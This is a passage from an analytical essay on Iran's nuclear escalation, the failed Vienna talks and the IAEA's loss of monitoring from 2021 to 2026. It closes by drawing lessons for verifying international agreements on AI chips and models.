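Weaker enforcement cannot explain Iran's move to 20% on 4 January 2021, when Trump was still president and his sanctions were in full force. Iran might have expected Biden to ease the sanctions, or might have judged that Trump was unlikely to start a war in his last two weeks in office. Weaker enforcement better explains Iran's escalation later in 2021 and afterwards, when oil sales to China recovered and Iran was better able to withstand a confrontation.

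Iran's restraint in 2020, often cited as evidence, fits both accounts. Iran renounced every limit in January but kept enrichment at 4.5% for the rest of the year. It may have feared Trump, who had just ordered the killing of Soleimani, or it may equally have been waiting for an election that could bring the United States back into the deal. Analysts at the Arms Control Association noted in September 2020 that production was not speeding up, and took this as support for Iran's promise to return to the limits in exchange for sanctions relief.

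The killing and the sabotage are better evidence of a reaction, because Iran moved within days of each. But they explain when Iran acted better than what it chose to do. The damage to the plant did not require Iran to enrich to 60%, and Iran announced that step a week after talks with the United States had opened, when a larger programme was more useful as a bargaining chip. Parliament was already working on the law when Fakhrizadeh was killed, and it had responded to pressure in this way long before Trump or Biden took office. Nikou's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* records that in November 2005 parliament passed a bill requiring the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol if the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council.

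In mid-2023 Iran cut its production of uranium enriched to 60% from about 9 kg a month to about 3 kg, while negotiating with the Biden administration over a prisoner exchange and access to $6 billion of Iranian money frozen in South Korea. By the end of November production was back at 9 kg. Neither government published an agreement linking the slowdown to these negotiations, but it suggests that Iran could still adjust enrichment in return for something it wanted. Iran also gave up little by slowing production, since it kept its centrifuges and nearly all of its stock.

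The surge in enrichment from December 2024 is hard to reconcile with the argument that pressure restrained Iran. It began under Biden, two weeks after the IAEA's board censured Iran, and continued after Trump restored maximum pressure in February 2025. Perhaps Iran wanted more leverage in the talks with Trump that opened that April, or a reserve in case of war.

The dates do not show whether Iran wanted a bargaining chip or the option of a bomb, because a government with either aim would accumulate uranium enriched to 60%. Iran's leaders may have wanted both, or disagreed among themselves, as the quarrel over the 2020 law suggests. The dates also do not show what Iran would have done if the United States had stayed in the deal, or if Biden had enforced the sanctions as hard as Trump did. A better test is whether Iran would give up the material in return for concessions, and in Vienna the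 other parties tried to find terms it would accept.

### The Vienna talks and the guarantee problem

Talks on restoring the deal opened in Vienna on 6 April 2021. Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between them. Both governments said they wanted to return to the 2015 terms, but they still had to agree on which sanctions the United States would lift, what Iran would do with its new enriched uranium and centrifuges, and who would move first. The sixth round ended on 20 June, two days after Iranians elected the hardliner Ebrahim Raisi as president. His government did not resume the talks until the end of November.

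By early March 2022 the text was almost complete. Then Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in February, demanded a written guarantee that the resulting sanctions would not affect its trade with Iran. The demand interrupted the talks when they were closest to success, and the EU suspended them on 11 March. Russia said within days that it had its guarantee, so its demand does not explain why the talks failed.

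The United States and Iran were still divided over the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to Khamenei. Trump had listed them as a foreign terrorist organisation in April 2019. Iran wanted the listing removed because it was part of the pressure campaign that followed the withdrawal. The Biden administration considered the listing a terrorism issue outside the nuclear deal and refused to drop it without something in return. By June 2022 the dispute had held up the talks for several months, according to the Arms Control Association. Other US sanctions on the Guards would have stayed in place even if the listing had been removed, so the dispute was largely about what each government could defend at home.

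A deeper difficulty was Iran's demand for a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again. Biden could not give one, since a successor could abandon a political commitment as easily as Trump had. A treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which Biden did not have. Even a treaty would not have guaranteed that the United States would stay, because presidents have left treaties too, as Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

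The demand was also practical, because a European or Asian company deciding whether to invest in Iran would have had to consider what would happen after the 2024 American election. If such companies stayed away, Iran would again get less from sanctions relief than the text seemed to offer. Negotiators reportedly discussed a grace period for foreign firms if the United States left. They also discussed letting Iran store its advanced centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, so that it could rebuild quickly if Washington broke its word. Storing them would have given Iran some protection, but only by allowing the fast rebuild that the other parties wanted to prevent.

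Iran could not fully restore the old position either. It could have diluted its enriched uranium or shipped it out, and The Iran Primer estimated in 2019 that Iran could remove its first excess within days or weeks. It could still have done this in May 2022 with its 43 kg enriched to 60% and 238 kg enriched to 20%. But it could not undo the experience it had gained. Critics warned of this as early as November 2019, when *Iran Commits Multiple Violations of the Nuclear Deal, Several Non-Reversible* (Albright and Stricker, 2019) argued that Iran could not fully undo some of its breaches. A year later the E3 spoke of "irreversible consequences" from Iran's work on advanced centrifuges. Rouhani boasted in December 2020 that Iran had progressed from the IR-1 and IR-2 to the IR-8 and IR-9.

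By early 2022 American officials had concluded that a restored deal would not bring back the full twelve months of breakout time. The limits would also have expired on their original dates, so the cap on centrifuges at Natanz would have lasted less than four more years. But a return to the 300 kg stockpile limit would still have lengthened breakout time from days to months. The loss of knowledge made a restored deal less valuable to the United States and Europe, but it was still far better for them than leaving Iran's programme as it was.

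On 8 August 2022 the EU circulated what it called a final text. Iran had by then reportedly stopped insisting that the terrorist listing be lifted. It now pressed for stronger guarantees and an end to the IAEA's inquiry into undeclared nuclear material, arguing that an open inquiry could become a pretext for new pressure. The agency's board had censured Iran over the inquiry in June, and Iran had responded by disconnecting cameras. The United States and the E3 could influence the board's votes, but they could not make the inspectors accept answers the agency had found "not technically credible". Iran could have moved the inquiry forward by giving better answers.

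Washington and Tehran blamed each other. The State Department said in June that the United States would conclude the deal at once if Iran dropped demands that went beyond it, and in September it called Iran's latest reply unconstructive. Iran said Washington was clinging to an "illusion of leverage-making" and would not reliably promise sanctions relief. On 10 September the E3 sided with the Americans, saying that Iran had reopened questions about its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that this cast doubt on its intentions. Their judgement carries some weight because they had opposed the American withdrawal and spent four years trying to save the deal, but it applies only to the August text. Iran's demand for a guarantee was a reasonable response to the 2018 withdrawal, even if no American president could meet it.

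Six days later a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of Iran's morality police, and protests spread across the country. The Biden administration then said the deal was no longer a priority. Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, later blamed the deadlock on an American belief that the protests might become a revolution. The talks had stalled before the protests began, but the protests may explain why nobody revived the August text.

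## How inspectors lost track of the programme, and what designers of AI agreements draw from it

Inspectors lost track of Iran's nuclear programme in two stages. Between February 2021 and June 2022, Iran ended the monitoring that let them track its centrifuges and uranium ore. Inspectors still measured the enriched uranium until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and they have not verified the stockpile since.

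Both losses interrupted what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from cameras, seals and visits that lets inspectors vouch for an inventory without recounting it. They can tell from an intact seal that nobody has opened a container, and from complete footage of a workshop what has left it.

### Centrifuges, 2021–22

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's monitoring measures on 23 February 2021, but it left the cameras running. The IAEA could service its equipment every three months. The recordings stayed under seal in Iran, and inspectors would see them only if Iran returned to the deal. This suited a government bargaining over sanctions, because Iran could withhold the information without destroying it.

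It also depended on every camera working. In June 2021 an incident that Iran blamed on sabotage damaged some of the agency's equipment and destroyed data at Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts. *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* (Davenport, 2021) reports that Iran agreed that September to let inspectors service their equipment, but then stopped them from replacing damaged cameras at one location. The cameras at Karaj were not replaced until December, and the IAEA could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime. The agency had already lost its continuous record of rotor tubes and bellows, but it could still hope to check Iran's future declarations against the surviving footage.

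A separate dispute ended that hope. On 8 June 2022 the agency's board censured Iran for failing to cooperate with the inquiry into four undeclared sites. Inspectors had found uranium particles at three of them. In a letter dated the same day, Iran announced that it would remove the equipment that its safeguards agreement did not require: 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at the heavy-water plant. The first cameras came down the next day. About 40 other cameras, which the agreement did require, stayed in place.

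Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, warned that the agency could tolerate a gap in monitoring of no more than three to four weeks. Workshops can make unrecorded parts when nobody is filming them, so the range of possible totals widens every month. Iran let the deadline pass. By September 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made, or how much heavy water and ore concentrate.

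Inspectors could still count the centrifuges that Iran had installed at its declared plants. Just before the strikes there were more than 20,000, in 125 full-sized cascades. But they did not know how many more Iran had built, or whether any of those were in a secret plant.

Iran chose to end the extra monitoring, but the deal had made this easy because the measures were voluntary. Iran could withdraw them in retaliation for a censure over a different issue.

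### Enriched uranium, June 2025

The safeguards agreement kept inspectors in the enrichment plants for another three years. The dates of their last checks, from the same IAEA report, show how far apart the two losses were:

| Subject | Last check before the strikes |
|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 |
| Online enrichment monitor at Natanz | June 2022 |
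| Enriched uranium stockpile | 17 May 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant at Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Pilot enrichment plant at Natanz | 11 June 2025 |

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, partly over the undeclared sites. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The same day, Iran told the agency it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning.

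Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that day that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded site. The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons with Iran's agreement, and it had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met.

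The figure of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which officials and news reports still use, is an estimate for 13 June 2025. The IAEA started from its May measurement and estimated the change since then from what it had seen, what Iran had told it and how much the plants usually produced. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of that uranium survived the bombing or where all of it is. The agency normally checks such material every month.

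The attack in June 2025 stopped the inspections. The fighting lasted only twelve days, but Iran has refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites ever since.

### Attempts to bring the inspectors back

In August 2025 Iran sent the IAEA a draft of new inspection rules. Inspectors would request visits to undamaged sites case by case. For the damaged sites, Iran would submit a report within a month of finalising the rules, and only then negotiate over what inspectors could do. Grossi answered that nothing permitted Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. He asked for updated design information and special reports on the enriched uranium at the damaged sites, and offered to adapt inspections to Iran's security concerns.

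Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in Cairo in September, but it set no date for inspections to resume, as Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) pointed out. When UN sanctions returned later that month, Iran said it would suspend cooperation again, according to Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), but it did not do so completely. Grossi told the board in November that inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, as IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reported. The board then demanded "precise information" about the uranium "without delay", and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, according to DeYoung's *Iran cancels new nuclear inspections it agreed to after bombing campaign* (2025).

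The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Ali Khamenei and other leaders. The strikes hit some nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), though the Arms Control Association judges that they did not fundamentally change the state of the programme. They also further reduced inspections. By mid-September inspectors had gone six months with virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

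Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. The *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) requires Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, by a method and timetable still to be negotiated. It contains no clause on inspectors' access. Iran also promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" until a final deal, but no one could check this because no one had established what the status quo was.

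Grossi announced a week later that inspections "will indeed take place". Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the same day that there was no plan to open the bombed sites. Opening them would have to wait for a final agreement and "practical steps" to lift US sanctions, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after Pakistan announced the memorandum, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

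By November 2026 the talks were deadlocked. In a report that month, the IAEA singled out the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran had announced the day before the 2025 attack. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Grossi thinks much of the uranium enriched to 60% is also stored. If both are right, Iran may have the material and a place to enrich it further in the same tunnels. There is no public evidence that Iran has resumed enrichment at the plants it declared earlier, according to FDD (2026).

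Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president publicly threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At the board meeting on 19 November, it asked whether the demand for immediate access was just an attempt to "gather intelligence for a renewed attack". It also pointed to a US offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that full inspection depended on an end to the attacks and credible assurances that they would not recur, according to Press TV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026).

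The United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents a visit, according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. Russia had insisted on earlier visits there in 2025 because of its own nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

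Iran reasonably fears that an inspector who located the uranium would reveal a target, because two governments that receive the agency's reports have bombed sites that appear in them. But that fear does not explain why Iran has refused even to give a written account of what happened to the material, which it could begin without revealing a precise location. The uncertainty also benefits Iran, because its enemies cannot be sure of destroying the uranium if they don't know where it is.

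### Why a fresh count would not be enough

Inspectors account for nuclear material by taking the last verified stock, adding what the plants have produced, subtracting what has been used or moved, and comparing the result with what they find. For Iran's enriched uranium, they have a starting figure from June 2025, which includes about 441 kg enriched to 60%. If Iran showed them 400 kg of that material, they would know that about 41 kg was missing, but they would still have to work out whether the bombing had buried or scattered it or Iran had hidden it.

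There is no such figure for the centrifuges. If inspectors counted 5,000 in a warehouse, they could not tell whether Iran had made 5,000 or 6,000. A thorough search might find more machines, but failing to find any would not prove that there were no others.

Even a small error in the count of Iran's centrifuges could matter. Making the first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium-235 from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, and 60% material has already had about 98% of that work, which leaves roughly 100 units. Iran's cascades averaged about 160 machines, so one hidden cascade of IR-1s, each performing at most one unit a year, could finish the enrichment in seven or eight months. Machines five times as fast would take six or seven weeks. This rough calculation ignores start-up time and losses, but it shows that inspectors would need to rule out an error of less than 1% of the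 centrifuges Iran had installed. It also shows that losing track of the uranium was more dangerous once inspectors had lost track of the centrifuges.

Inspectors could establish a new baseline if the government helped. In the early 1990s South Africa opened the production records of its dismantled weapons programme, and the IAEA used them to reconstruct how much material the country had made. Iran would have to open its centrifuge workshops' records of the parts they made and the steel and carbon fibre they used, and let inspectors question staff and visit undeclared places. The steps Grossi proposed in August 2025 would begin with the uranium, for which the agency still has a figure to compare against. In November 2026 the IAEA again suggested that Iran consider "technical and gradual measures". These steps would not fully restore the old certainty about centrifuges, but consistent records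 from several sources would make a large stock harder to hide.

### What designers of AI agreements take from the case

Researchers who design international limits on artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so many proposals would have inspectors count and monitor the chips.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) used the record of nuclear inspection to assess whether states could verify limits on AI. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation would include building an incomplete inspection system early, with powers that states could extend quickly when they had the political will. The loss of the inspectors' cameras in Iran is a warning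 about this proposal, because a state can also dismantle a partial system quickly if the inspectors' access is voluntary. *Governing dual-use technologies*, by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), compared nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, including how each had dealt with violations. Both works use Iran as one example among several, and both came out before the strikes of 2025.

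Later work on AI agreements addresses the same problem of what happens when a state leaves, though it does not base its arguments on Iran. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would require twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year the departing state would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. A July 2026 paper on exit from AI agreements ties the length of notice to the time needed to build data centres.

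That resembles the reasoning behind the twelve-month breakout time, since both give other governments time to respond. But even a notice period as long as the building time would do little to restrain a state that already had large data centres, because it would only need to change what its chips were running. Iran was in a comparable position because the 2015 deal had let it store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them.

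Iran's conduct also suggests a gap in any rule that requires notice of withdrawal. Iran ended the monitoring without leaving either the deal or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so such a rule would not have applied, and the first cameras came down a day after its letter. An AI agreement would need separate rules for a party that stays in but stops cooperating. It could, for example, require monitoring data to be stored outside the country as it is collected, encrypted so that no single government can read it. If the IAEA had held such copies of its recordings, Iran could still have stopped new recording, but it could not have withheld the existing footage.

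### Where the comparison breaks down

Advanced AI chips should be easier to count than Iran's centrifuges in one respect. Iran made its own centrifuges, so its workshops held the only full record. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and their sales records could give inspectors a baseline that the inspected state does not control. Smuggling or domestic chip production would weaken that baseline. Companies have also sold millions of chips without any international register, so inspectors under an AI agreement might start with the kind of uncertainty about machines that inspectors in Iran faced only after 2021.

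Software is harder to control than uranium. If uranium is taken from a store, inspectors can find the loss by checking what remains against the records. A trained AI model is a file, and someone can copy it during a short gap in monitoring and leave the original in place, so no later count of files would reveal the copy. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on counting the chips needed to run the model, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

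The balance of power would also be different in an AI agreement between the United States and China. Iran accepted inspection by an agency whose board included much stronger states that could punish it with sanctions or bombs. No outside power could do the same to the United States or China. Iran also had no inspectors in American plants, so it lost no access of its own when it removed the cameras. Arms control between Washington and Moscow may be a better guide, because each side inspected the other and stood to lose its own access if it expelled the other's inspectors.
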